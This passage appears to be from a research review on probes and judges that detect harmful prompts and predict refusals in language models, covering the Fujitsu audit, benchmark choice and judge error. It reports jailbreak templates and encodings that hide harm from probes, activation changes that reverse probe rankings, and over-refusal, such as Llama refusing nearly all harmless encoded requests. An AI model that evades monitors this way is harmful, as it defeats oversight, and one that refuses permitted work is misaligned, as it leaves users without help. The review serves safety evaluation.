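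Sim and Park also compared logistic regression with a simple difference between the two groups' averages. Like Cao and colleagues, they measured separation as the gap between average scores relative to their spread. These are the results when the probes had to work on one of the three hardest benchmarks:

| Method | Separation on training benchmarks | Separation on new benchmark | Average share kept |
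|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.80 | 0.85 | 31% |
| Difference between averages | 1.06 | 0.95 | 92% |

Logistic regression separated the prompts far better than the difference between averages did on the training benchmarks, but slightly worse on the new one. It can put weight on anything that helps sort the training prompts, including quirks of their sources. The difference between averages is less able to do this, so its separation on the training benchmarks was a more reliable guide to performance on new data.

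### Probes that beat word counts

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) offers evidence that probes can detect more than individual words. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, and tested them on types of prompt left out of training. Their AUROC was 0.878 to 0.931 across four base models, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier, which counted short sequences of characters.

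The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on outside data. On OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640. The margin was 0.20 for the largest model but only 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B, where the confidence intervals overlapped. Li and colleagues found that probes beat a word-based classifier by a wider margin on outside data.

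Word counts are a weak baseline, however. Mishra and colleagues found that classifiers using a general-purpose text representation did about as well as trained probes. The probes Tsatsos tested flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts but at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. These probes had learned more than single words, but part of what they had learned was whether a request sounds harmful.

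### Harm in the middle of a prompt

In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, using only the activations at each prompt's last token. The probes missed many of the same harmful requests when those requests were placed inside jailbreak templates. The table also includes a second detector, described below, that tracks activations across the user's whole message.

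| Share of prompts flagged | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful, last token | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Jailbreaks, last token | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Safe XSTest prompts, last token | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Jailbreaks, whole message | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Safe XSTest prompts, whole message | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

The last-token probes missed 696 jailbreaks in total. Doda could locate the original request in 279 of them, and in all 279 the same probe detected harm at the request but not at the end of the prompt. A low score at the last token therefore does not necessarily mean that the model did not represent the harm.

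High scores earlier in a prompt are weak evidence on their own, though. When Doda scored each prompt by its highest-scoring token, the probes flagged every jailbreak but also every safe XSTest prompt. On Llama, the safe prompts' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.998 at their peak and 0.229 at the last token.

The second detector gives better evidence. Doda fitted one statistical model to the sequences of activations from plain harmful prompts and another to those from plain harmless prompts. The detector flags a prompt if its sequence is sufficiently more likely under the first model than under the second. It caught 652 of the 696 missed jailbreaks and flagged fewer safe prompts than the last-token probe.

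But the safe prompts weren't wrapped in jailbreak templates, so the probe could be responding partly to the templates. Putting harmless requests inside the same templates would test this. Doda also didn't measure refusals, so the models may have refused jailbreaks that the probe missed.

### Changing harmful and harmless prompts alike

Luo and colleagues also tested whether their harmfulness score, which tended to rank successful jailbreaks below failed ones, still measured harmfulness after changes in wording. They applied each transformation to both harmful and harmless prompts, so that the change couldn't reveal which prompts were harmful.

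| Test prompts | AUROC | F1 at the original cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Original type | 0.985 | 0.925 |
| Translated and returned to English | 0.987 | 0.950 |
| Paraphrased | 0.858 | 0.734 |
| Translated into Chinese | 0.802 | 0.731 |
| Translated into French | 0.778 | 0.688 |

The ranking got worse in most of these tests but remained useful, while performance at the fixed cutoff fell more. Luo and colleagues conclude that thresholds fail before rankings do. The two measures use different scales, so comparing the sizes of the drops gives only rough evidence for this.

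A test on WildJailbreak shows the problem with cutoffs more directly. A cutoff set to flag 1% of the original harmless prompts flagged only 0.2% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak and caught 3% of the harmful ones, whereas a cutoff chosen for the new data would have caught 25%. But a cutoff chosen by giving harmful and harmless prompts equal weight worked well, with an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak, almost equal to the best possible value of 0.796.

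Encoding is a more extreme disguise. Luo and colleagues used base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols, and two ciphers that replace each letter with another a fixed distance along the alphabet. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, the score had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. A simple measure of how varied the characters are, computed without a language model, reached 0.997 to 1.000 because it only had to recognise encoded text. The score's high AUROC therefore doesn't show that it detects hidden harm.

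When the researchers encoded both groups, the AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52. Averages on four other models were 0.50 to 0.51. The earlier result therefore came from the encoding, not from recognition of harm.

Encoding may have hidden the harm from the probe only because the models couldn't read the text. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) that none of their four models could read base64, including the Llama model that Luo and colleagues mainly used. By contrast, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of up to 0.9885 in models fine-tuned on character ciphers. If that test encoded the harmless prompts too, it suggests that a probe can find harm in encoded text when the model has learned to read it.

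### A model that refuses everything

A model that can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones might answer them all or refuse them all. Zhang and colleagues tested this using an encoding that their models could usually read. They took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, replaced 21 Latin letters with Cyrillic lookalikes, and added a line saying that the request was encoded.

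| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Encoded: harmful refused | Encoded: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Under encoding, the difference between Llama's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests fell from 82 percentage points to zero. Llama gave almost no harmful answers, but it was also no longer useful for encoded requests. A test with only harmful prompts would not measure this loss of usefulness and would rank Llama as the safest model.

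Most of the change in Llama came from the line announcing the encoding. When the researchers put that line above ordinary text, Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests. The line made almost no difference to Qwen, which refused more harmless requests only when the researchers changed the letters.

The judge also labeled answers as refusals if they only repeated the prompt or were irrelevant. When two other language models checked the judge's labels, they put about half to two-thirds of its refusals in this category. Such answers are harmless, but they aren't evidence of a decision to refuse.

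Zhang and colleagues also measured separation inside the models with a probe trained on the plain requests, and it separated the encoded versions almost perfectly. They later withdrew this result because the probe had been trained on the same requests and could identify each one. On new requests, its AUROC was only 0.618 to 0.811 across the four models, and prompt length alone could reach 0.654.

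All four models nevertheless refused at least 91% of the encoded harmful requests. With so few prompts, this is only tentative evidence about the probe, but it fits the behavioural result that a model can be poor at telling harmful requests from harmless ones without giving harmful answers. Whether a model refuses seems to depend largely on what it does by default with unfamiliar text. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, complied with most harmful requests in Yoruba but refused almost everything written with Cyrillic lookalikes.

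A model can also get better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones while its refusal of harmful requests hardly changes. Zhang and colleagues compared three successive stages of Tülu 3's safety training. Between the first and last stages, refusal of encoded harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%, while refusal of encoded harmful requests went from 99% to 94%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. A developer who tested only harmful prompts would have missed the improvement and might have concluded that the model was becoming less safe.

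## The Fujitsu audit: probes tested against generated answers

Li and colleagues at Fujitsu ran two linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activation at the end of a prompt asking for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. The probe trained on input labels scored the request 0.998 out of 1 for harmfulness, while the probe trained on behaviour labels scored it 0.069 for the risk of an unsafe answer. The model replied, "I can't fulfill that request." Both scores were right, because the request was harmful and the answer was safe, but using the first score to predict the answer would have given the wrong result.

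The example comes from an audit of four instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B) in five scenarios:

- Test framing puts a request inside text that looks like a benchmark or like casual conversation.
- Jailbreaks add an attack template.
- Persona shift changes the character the model is playing.
- Sycophancy puts pressure on the model over several turns.
- Code-switching mixes English with another language.

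Repeated runs with different random seeds, plus two base models, bring the total to 60 combinations of scenario, model and seed.

### Eleven tests for three kinds of claim

Before the final runs, the researchers wrote down eleven tests, eight about prediction, one about robustness and two about causes. In the table, a point is 0.01 of AUROC.

| Claim | Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
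| Prediction | Data | Training examples are real, varied and balanced | Partial: 4 of 22 checks failed |
| Prediction | Layer | The chosen layer is in the middle or later part of the network, with results for nearby layers | Pass |
| Prediction | Shortcut | Paraphrasing costs less than 15 points | Pass |
| Prediction | Transfer | AUROC is at least 0.75 on kinds of harm left out of training | Pass |
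| Prediction | Length | Matching prompts by length changes AUROC by at most 5 points | Partial |
| Prediction | Natural data | AUROC is at least 0.70 on data such as real user conversations | Partial: 4 of 8 datasets tested |
| Prediction | Input only | The probe beats a classifier on the model's input word vectors by 10 points | Pass |
| Prediction | Shuffled labels | Retraining on random labels gives an AUROC near 0.5 | Pass |
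| Robustness | Obfuscation | None; reports the AUROC lost when an attacker alters the activations | Reported only |
| Cause | Triangulation | Three causal methods rank prompts similarly by effect size | Fail in all four models |
| Cause | Specificity | Removing the probe's direction leaves other abilities intact | Llama passed, Qwen3 failed, two untested |

A probe that detects only whether a request is harmful could pass all eight prediction tests. The researchers need behaviour labels and a baseline to find out whether the probe predicts the model's answers.

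### How the comparator changes the verdict

The audit measures a probe's advantage as

advantage = AUROC(probe) − AUROC(comparator)

with the same prompts and labels for both. The table shows how much the advantage depends on the comparator in the test-framing scenario.

| Comparator | Labels | Probe | Comparator | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | Original audit labels | varies by run | 0.31 to 0.49 | about +0.40 |
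| Pool of three judges | Input | 0.98 | 0.90 | +0.08 |
| Pool of three judges | Behaviour | 0.83 | 0.84 | −0.01 |
| Best single judge | Input | 0.98 | 0.965 | +0.018 |
| Best single judge | Behaviour | 0.83 | 0.842 | −0.010 |

The first comparator, a phrase matcher, searches answers for 16 patterns typical of refusals. It scored below chance in every instruction-tuned model, meaning it ranked cases backwards, and this accounts for much of the probe's lead. The largest lead was 0.611, in a Qwen3 run where the probe scored 0.923 and the matcher 0.312. Reversing the matcher's ranking would raise its score to 0.688 and cut the lead to 0.235.

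The pool is a better comparator, but it takes the highest of three judges' scores, so a single judge's mistake can decide the ranking. Suppose the judges score a harmful request 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and a harmless one 0.1, 0.2 and 0.95. Two judges rank the pair correctly, but the pool scores the harmless request higher, at 0.95 against 0.9. On input labels, the three judges had average AUROCs of 0.965, 0.904 and 0.685, and the pool had 0.905. Comparing the probe with the best judge instead of the pool removes most of the probe's lead.

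On average, the probe predicted behaviour no better than the pool or the best judge, but this varied by model. The probe scored higher than the pool on Qwen3 (0.92 to 0.88) and lower on Mistral (0.84 to 0.90).

The small gaps of +0.018 and −0.010 don't show that probes and judges are equally good, because Li and colleagues chose the best judge for each kind of label and the best of three probe types for each model after seeing the results. In a separate analysis of 50 comparisons, they tested whether the probe was at most 0.03 worse than its comparator. After they accounted for repeated requests, the probe met this standard in 13 comparisons and failed it in 12, and the other 25 were inconclusive.

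The researchers had accidentally reversed the scores of a 72-billion-parameter judge, which gave the Qwen3 probe an apparent lead of 0.818. After they corrected the error, the lead was 0.030.

In Mishra and colleagues' tests on reworded prompts, the result also depended on what the probe was compared with. Their linear probe, with a median AUROC of 0.809, beat word counts (0.75) but not a classifier on a general-purpose text representation or Llama Guard 3 (both 0.811).

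Refusal phrases are also a poor way to judge whether a model refused. In a check of 135 answers to harmful requests, none of which contained a listed refusal phrase, only 13 answers gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words.

A monitor may also add little because it mostly flags requests the model already refuses. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) attributes much of this overlap to explicit wording, which makes both refusals and alarms more likely. It recommends reporting how many harmful requests a monitor catches among those the model would answer. Comparing a probe with a judge over all requests doesn't measure this.

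Even if the probe performed no better than judging generated answers, it could be preferable because it is faster. In one timing test, processing the prompt took about 1.2% of the time needed to generate and judge an answer. The Fujitsu team also simulated a system that sends only some cases to the judges, and found that sending 35% of them preserved 99% of the judges' AUROC. But the team chose that percentage using the same results, and didn't measure how many unsafe answers the system would miss.

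### Scenarios that spoiled the comparison

Across all 60 combinations, the probe's average advantage was +0.027. This near tie is an average of very different results.

| Scenario | Average advantage | Probe ahead / tied / behind |
|---|---|---|
| Test framing | +0.385 | 12 / 0 / 0 |
| Jailbreaks | +0.003 | 2 / 9 / 1 |
| Persona shift | +0.204 | 11 / 1 / 0 |
| Sycophancy | −0.241 | 0 / 0 / 12 |
| Code-switching | −0.217 | 0 / 3 / 9 |

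In the persona scenario, answer length explains most of the apparent success. For this check the researchers used a score designed to find requests that a model recognises as harmful but answers anyway:

score = predicted harmfulness − predicted refusal

A request with predictions of 0.95 and 0.20 scores 0.75, while one with 0.95 and 0.90 scores 0.05. The labels recorded whether a follow-up request succeeded.

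| Model | Probe score | Answer length alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.728 | 0.995 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.583 | 0.655 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.665 | 0.640 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.548 | 0.710 |

Answer length predicted the labels better than the probe did in three of the four models. Refusals are often short and compliant answers long, so this doesn't make the labels wrong. But on Llama the labels nearly match a split between short and long answers, so a probe could do well by predicting length. Unlike answer length, the probe's score is available before the model answers.

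For sycophancy, the problem was the labels. Llama Guard often disagreed with two larger language models about which answers were unsafe, while those two mostly agreed with each other. The probe lost all 12 comparisons, but it isn't clear what it failed to predict. The larger models' agreement doesn't prove them right, because they could share the same mistakes.

The jailbreak comparison provides almost no evidence about behaviour. It used 200 requests with one style of attack, and every answer falls in the same class under the separate set of behaviour labels, so the outcome AUROC is undefined. The near tie in the table comes from a different set of labels.

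In a larger code-switching test, the harm probe's AUROC averaged 0.503, and retraining on ten languages didn't help. The effects on individual models also varied between runs. Retraining raised Mistral's AUROC by 0.033 in one run and lowered it by 0.034 in another with a larger training set.

### Flaws in the original data

Some of the wrappers in the test-framing prompts numbered their items, and the numbers correlated with the labels. If most harmful requests had low numbers, for example, a probe could score well just by detecting the number. The audit's paraphrase test left these numbers in place, so a probe could pass it and still rely on them.

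*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes a related problem with probes meant to detect whether a prompt comes from a test. The probes mostly tracked the format of benchmark prompts, and failed when the researcher applied that format to other prompts. Format alone is less of a problem in the Fujitsu audit, where the labels concern harm and answers, unless part of the format correlates with those labels.

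The 1,000 test-framing prompts contain only 700 distinct requests, and some probes had the same request in both their training and test data. Those probes could have succeeded partly by memorizing requests. The general harm probes were trained on a separate collection, but it may have included requests from HarmBench and Alpaca, which also supplied the test requests. Li and colleagues can no longer recover the exact mixture, so nobody can check how much the training and test requests overlapped.

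The original answers came from raw text completion, without the models' chat templates. Templates affect refusal, as Zhao and colleagues found when they removed the tokens that open the assistant's turn. Mishra and colleagues repeated that experiment on 18 models and found that the drop in refusals mostly reflected incoherent answers, with no rise in compliance. Labels from raw completion may therefore be a poor guide to how the same models behave as chat assistants.

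The main comparison averaged the scores from whatever probe types were available for a run. With one seed these were harmfulness and refusal probes, while other seeds could also include probes for deception, sycophancy and test framing. The +0.385 in the scenario table therefore doesn't describe any single detector that a developer could deploy.

In an earlier draft, the Fujitsu team reported agreement between human annotators and the sycophancy labels, but it withdrew those figures because it could not recover the annotators' completed sheets. All the behaviour labels therefore depend on automated judges. The team still proposes a human check of 200 answers, only two of which the judges labelled unsafe. The check could reveal unsafe answers that the judges missed, but it would provide very little evidence about whether their "unsafe" labels are correct.

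The team disclosed these problems, along with five sets of changes it made after it had set the tests. None of the changes turned a failed test into a pass, and most made the probes look worse, so they are less likely to have been an attempt to rescue a favourable result. The problems in the original data remained, so the team ran a new study.

### Probes trained on the answers

The new study gave every numbered wrapper the same number and kept all copies of a request together when splitting the data into training and test sets. For each model, the researchers trained a logistic regression probe on behaviour labels, using one fixed layer at the last token of the prompt. They chose the probe's settings using only the training data. An answer counted as unsafe if at least three of four judges labelled it unsafe.

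The table gives results for answers generated with the models' own chat templates. The last column shows how well the probe ranks the answers when all the requests are harmful.

| Model | Unsafe answers, of 1,000 | Outcome AUROC, all requests (95% interval) | Outcome AUROC, 500 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 0.983 (0.967 to 0.995) | 0.973 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42 | 0.889 (0.807 to 0.947) | 0.850 |
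| Mistral 7B | 174 | 0.899 (0.859 to 0.932) | 0.810 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52 | 0.938 (0.904 to 0.966) | 0.898 |

When tested only on harmful requests, the probes ranked those that got unsafe answers above those the model refused in 81% to 97% of pairs, before the model had generated any text. This is the audit's most important result, because a probe that only recognised harmful requests would not be expected to rank them this way. It agrees with Luo and colleagues, whose classifier trained on outcomes reached 0.930 on wrapped harmful requests.

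Mistral's AUROC fell by 0.089 when the researchers excluded harmless requests, so part of its overall score came from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. On Llama the difference was only 0.010.

Even with Llama's score of 0.983, the probe could raise many false alarms, because unsafe answers were rare. For example, a cutoff that caught 45 of the 49 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the 951 others would raise about 48 false alarms, slightly more than its correct ones. The small number of unsafe answers also makes the estimates less certain, and the printed intervals leave out the variation that would come from retraining the probes.

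The probes' AUROC rose from 0.808 to 0.983 for Llama and from 0.721 to 0.938 for Gemma when the chat template replaced raw completion. For Qwen3 and Mistral, it changed by less than 0.03. The two conditions produced different answers and therefore different labels, so the improvement may not come only from the template's effect on the activations. Even so, a probe's reported accuracy applies only to the prompt format in which the researchers tested it.

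The researchers also tested probes on 400 unsafe and 400 safe prompts from Aegis 2.0, an outside dataset with its own labels. They trained these probes on input labels from the test-framing scenario and did not adjust them for the new prompts. The probes' AUROC was 0.873 to 0.886 across the four models, compared with 0.607 for a word-count classifier trained on the same data. The probes had learned something about harm that carried over to another source and that word counts did not capture.

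However, this result concerns requests, and there is no matching outside test for answers. The probes trained on behaviour labels may do worse on unfamiliar prompts, as Kirch and colleagues found when they left attack methods out of training. For both kinds of label, a classifier using a general-purpose text representation would also be a stricter comparison than one using word counts.

### Robustness and causes

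In the original test-framing scenario, small direct changes to the activations reversed the probes' rankings. A probe that predicts well on ordinary prompts may therefore still fail against an attacker who can alter the model's internals.

The specificity test measures whether a direction affects safety without affecting the model's other abilities. In Llama, removing the probe's direction left the general knowledge score almost unchanged (61.0% before, 61.4% after) and did not reduce the maths score (76% before, 81% after). Qwen3 failed because its maths score fell from 25% to 22%, a difference of three problems out of 100. It also scored 10.6% on a multiple-choice test where guessing would give 25%, and zero on coding. Such low scores suggest a fault in the test setup, so this failure is weak evidence about the direction.

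The other causal test compares three ways of measuring how strongly a direction affects the model's output:

- Steering adds a logistic regression probe's direction to the activations.
- Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate what would happen if activations from one prompt replaced those from another.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction along which swapping values between prompts changes the output in the intended way.

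Each method gives an effect size for every prompt. To pass, a model needs a Spearman correlation of at least 0.6 between the effect sizes from every pair of methods. Steering and DAS had correlations of 0.44 to 0.80 with each other, but their correlations with attribution patching were only −0.20 to 0.05, so all four models failed.

The agreement test can fail even when a direction does affect refusal, so this failure doesn't show that the directions have no effect. Suppose one method estimates that a direction raises the chance of refusal by 70, 71 and 72 percentage points on three prompts, while another estimates 72, 71 and 70. Both estimates are large for every prompt, but their rankings have a correlation of −1. In a separate analysis, Li and colleagues found that interventions changed refusal by 70.8 points in Llama and 45.8 in Gemma on held-out prompts, yet the agreement test still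 failed.

The failure does show that a single method's effect sizes can't be taken as the direction's true effect on each prompt. Two of the methods also have known errors that could produce disagreement. Attribution patching assumes that the output changes in a straight line. If an output equals a² and a rises from 1 to 3, the output rises by 8. The gradient at the starting point is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, and the error is as large as the estimate. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive a correction from the curvature:

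corrected change = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where δ is the change in the activation and H describes how the gradient itself changes. In the example, the added term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which gives the right answer. A version that applies the correction in five steps cut the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B. The Fujitsu team used a variant of attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

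How well attribution patching approximates real replacement also depends on the model. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, the two methods ranked effects almost identically in one model (Spearman correlation 0.972), but their rankings were nearly unrelated in another (0.097).

DAS can also exaggerate effects. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares the effect of swapping one learned direction with the effect of copying the whole activation. In a sentiment task on Qwen2.5 0.5B, the learned direction moved the model's answer three times as far as the whole activation did. This is possible because the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up, so a part with an effect of 3 and a remainder with an effect of −2 give a total of 1. The usual training objective favours such directions because it rewards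 larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the objective to match the whole activation's effect, most of the excess disappeared.

The better agreement between steering and DAS isn't independent confirmation either, because both intervene along a single direction. The only justification for the 0.6 threshold is the team's judgement. Researchers could calibrate it using the cases in Llama and Gemma where interventions clearly changed refusal. They could run the three methods on many directions with known effects and on random directions with none, then check whether any level of agreement separates the two groups.

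## How to validate a separation score

The Fujitsu team had to run a second study because numbered wrappers, repeated requests and unreliable labels had spoiled much of the first. A careful design can prevent most of these problems. Suppose a developer has a chat model and a probe that scores prompts for harmfulness, and wants to know whether the scores predict harmful answers. The test could go like this:

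1. Write down the claim, including the model, the prompt format, the kind of answer the score should predict, and the result that would count as failure.
2. Choose the unit. To predict which requests a model will answer, compare prompts within that model. To rank models by safety, treat each model as one data point.
3. Collect harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subjects, and put both in the same wrappers.
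4. Generate answers with the model's chat template, once with fixed decoding (always the most likely next token) and several times with random sampling.
5. Label every answer for refusal and for harmful content, and have people check some of the labels.
6. Train the probe and set its cutoff on some sources of prompts, then score prompts from other sources.
7. Compare the score with a word-count classifier and with a judge, using the same prompts and labels for all three.

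For a claim about prompts, the main result is the AUROC for predicting refusal among harmful requests only. This restriction prevents a probe from scoring high just by recognising harm.

Fixed decoding makes the test repeatable, while sampling shows more of what users might see. If a model has a 20% chance of giving a harmful answer to a request, at least one of five samples will be harmful 67% of the time, but most of the five will be harmful only 6% of the time. Before seeing the results, the developer should choose whether to count any harmful sample, which suits a test of attackers who can keep trying, or only a harmful majority, which suits a test of typical use. Small differences should be checked with repeated runs, because the difference between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests moved by 1 to 6 percentage points when Zhang and colleagues reran their tests.

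### What the benchmarks label

Five public benchmarks appear throughout this research, and they supply different things.

| Benchmark | What it supplies | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful requests and a classifier for answers | How often a model gives harmful answers |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests on matching themes | Whether a score or a refusal depends on harm or only on topic |
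| StrongREJECT | Harmful requests and a scoring guide for answers | Whether an answer that isn't a refusal gives real help |
| WildJailbreak | Harmful and harmless prompts, both plain and in the style of jailbreaks | Whether separation survives a jailbreak's wording |
| XSTest | 250 safe prompts that sound alarming, and unsafe ones for contrast | False alarms and over-refusal |

Testing a claim about refusal also requires the model's own responses, which no benchmark can supply. JailbreakBench is the best starting point of the five because its matched themes make it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting the topic.

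All five date from 2023 or 2024, and researchers still used them in 2026. Developers may have trained newer models on these public prompts, so a model that refuses them may not refuse new ones. OR-Bench and *Beyond Over-Refusal* provide newer prompts, but these are all safe requests that sound harmful, so they test only for over-refusal.

Most benchmarks also lack harmless encoded prompts. Zhang and colleagues searched XSTest and OR-Bench for any mention of encoding or ciphers and found none, while most tests of encoded attacks contain only harmful requests. Anyone who studies encoded prompts therefore has to encode harmless ones too. Without them, a model that refuses everything would look safe, even with a better judge.

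### How judge errors distort the results

A fairly accurate judge can still give a very misleading rate of harmful answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful. A judge that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 90 harmful answers and 90 harmless ones. The measured rate is 18%, nearly twice the true rate of 10%.

If the developer knows both error rates, a simple formula recovers the true rate:

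true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The corrected rate is (0.18 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10. The correction works only if the judge's error rates apply to the answers being tested. A judge may make more mistakes in Yoruba than in English, or on role-play than on plain requests, so the developer should estimate its error rates separately for each language and type of request.

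The same mistakes also lower a probe's measured AUROC. Half of the flagged answers in this example are really harmless, and about 1.2% of the unflagged ones are really harmful. If the judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the probe's scores, then

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (0.50 − 0.012) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

so even a perfect probe would measure only 0.74. Mistakes can also flatter a probe. If the judge and the probe both react to alarming words, they will agree on many cases that both get wrong.

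An easy check is to run the judge on answers to harmless requests, where almost every "harmful" label must be a mistake. Zhang and colleagues did this with a judge that outputs yes or no for whether a jailbreak succeeded. It flagged 61–70% of the answers, so they reported only refusal rates, which came from a different judge.

Aziz and colleagues had people check 600 of their refusal labels. The judge agreed with them on 92.5%, which sounds very good, but many of these were easy cases. Two labellers can agree often just because one label is common, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

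kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa between people and the judge was 0.787, which implies that they would have agreed on about 65% of answers by chance. The judge's F1 for refusals was 0.835. With 45 disagreements, that F1 implies that people and the judge both saw a refusal in only about 114 answers. The judge was therefore less reliable on refusals than the 92.5% overall agreement suggests.

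Agreement between judges also varies with the kind of conversation. Li and colleagues compared three judges on 200 of Llama's answers in each scenario. Average kappa was 0.89 for code-switching, 0.83 for jailbreaks, 0.72 for persona shift and only 0.44 for sycophancy. In the sycophancy scenario, the two larger models had a kappa of 0.80 with each other, but Llama Guard had kappas of only 0.24 and 0.28 with them. Changing the judge can also change the conclusion about a probe, as Luo and colleagues found with AutoDAN-Turbo.

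Raw agreement is almost meaningless when labels are rare. If two judges each flag two of 200 answers but choose different ones, they agree on 98% of the answers and have a kappa of about −0.01. A human check should therefore include many answers the judge flagged and a random sample of those it didn't, with the results weighted by how common each group is. The people checking shouldn't see the judge's labels.

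When a judge is compared with the probe, its own verdicts should also be kept out of the behaviour labels. Otherwise, its score will partly reflect agreement with itself. Li and colleagues avoided this in part of their audit by building the labels from the other judges' votes.

### Keeping sources apart

Shortcuts are especially easy to learn when some datasets contain only harmful prompts and others only harmless ones, because any feature that identifies the dataset then also predicts the label.

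Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this inflates results. The study combined 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts in total, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads, such as emails). Ordinary cross-validation splits the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part in turn, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. Fomin compared this with leaving out one whole dataset at a time.

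Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. Across four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, ordinary cross-validation overstated AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 points. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the activations with 89% accuracy, so the probes could have used dataset identity as a shortcut. Balancing the classes, reweighting the examples and two other standard remedies did not close the gap.

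Some of the gap may come from how Fomin combined the results. Eleven of the datasets contain only one class, so AUROC can't be computed for each of them separately. Fomin therefore pooled scores from probes trained on different data, and those scores may not share a scale. But accuracy also fell by as much as 25 points on datasets that contain both classes. Sim and Park found a drop in the same range for single-layer probes, about 10 points in AUROC.

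Fomin's labels describe prompts, but a prompt's source can also predict labels that describe the model's behaviour. If one jailbreak template usually works and another usually fails, a probe can predict success by recognising the template. The developer should hold out whole templates as well as whole datasets, and should keep every paraphrase, translation and wrapped version of a request on the same side of the split. Luo and colleagues, for example, split their original prompts before creating any variants.

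Researchers should also use only the training data to choose the token where the probe reads activations. In Fomin's tests, probes that read the last token of the user's message classified 43% of HarmBench correctly, compared with 65% for probes that read the last token of the whole prompt. On a collection of email attacks, probes scored 71% at the end of the user's message and 29% at the end of the whole prompt. A researcher who tries both positions and reports the better one for each test set will overstate how well the probe works on new prompts.

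### How many prompts and models

The precision of an outcome AUROC depends mostly on the rarer kind of answer. For a useless score, with m harmful answers and n others, the standard error is about

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

With 10 harmful answers and 90 others, the standard error is 0.097, so a useless score would usually fall between 0.31 and 0.69. Adding 900 more harmless answers narrows that range only to 0.32–0.68, while 100 harmful answers and 900 others narrow it to 0.44–0.56. A developer whose model rarely gives harmful answers will need a larger set of harmful requests or stronger attacks before the test is informative. The calculation assumes independent prompts, so ten versions of one request should not count as ten prompts.

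Testing whether a separation score ranks models by refusal rate requires a different calculation, because each model provides only one data point, even with a thousand prompts. Four models can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. A score that ranks them exactly by refusal rate has a perfect rank correlation, but a random ranking would do the same one time in 24. A two-sided test also counts the exact reverse order, which gives p = 2/24, or about 0.083, so even a perfect ranking of four models can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

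With five models, a perfect ranking gives p = 2/120 = 0.017, but swapping one pair of neighbours raises it to 10/120 = 0.083. With six models, p is still 12/720 = 0.017 after one such swap. These figures assume that the models are independent, which several versions of Llama would not be. Ranking models by size can also give much the same order as ranking them by separation score, as the Alignment Quality Index results showed, so a larger sample should include models of similar size with different safety training.

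Before ranking models, it helps to check whether their refusal rates differ by more than chance. Zhang and colleagues simulated four identical models, each answering the same 100 prompts, and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates. For encoded harmful requests, the typical gap was 4 percentage points. Their real models differed by 8 points, only just outside the range expected by chance (p = 0.03), so there was very little difference for a separation score to predict. An earlier simulation that ignored differences in difficulty between prompts had given p = 0.12.

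### False alarms and calibration

A filter that runs on every request needs a very low false-alarm rate. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 80% of harmful requests while flagging 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would catch 80 harmful ones and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. Llorente-Saguer therefore recommends reporting the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate alongside AUROC.

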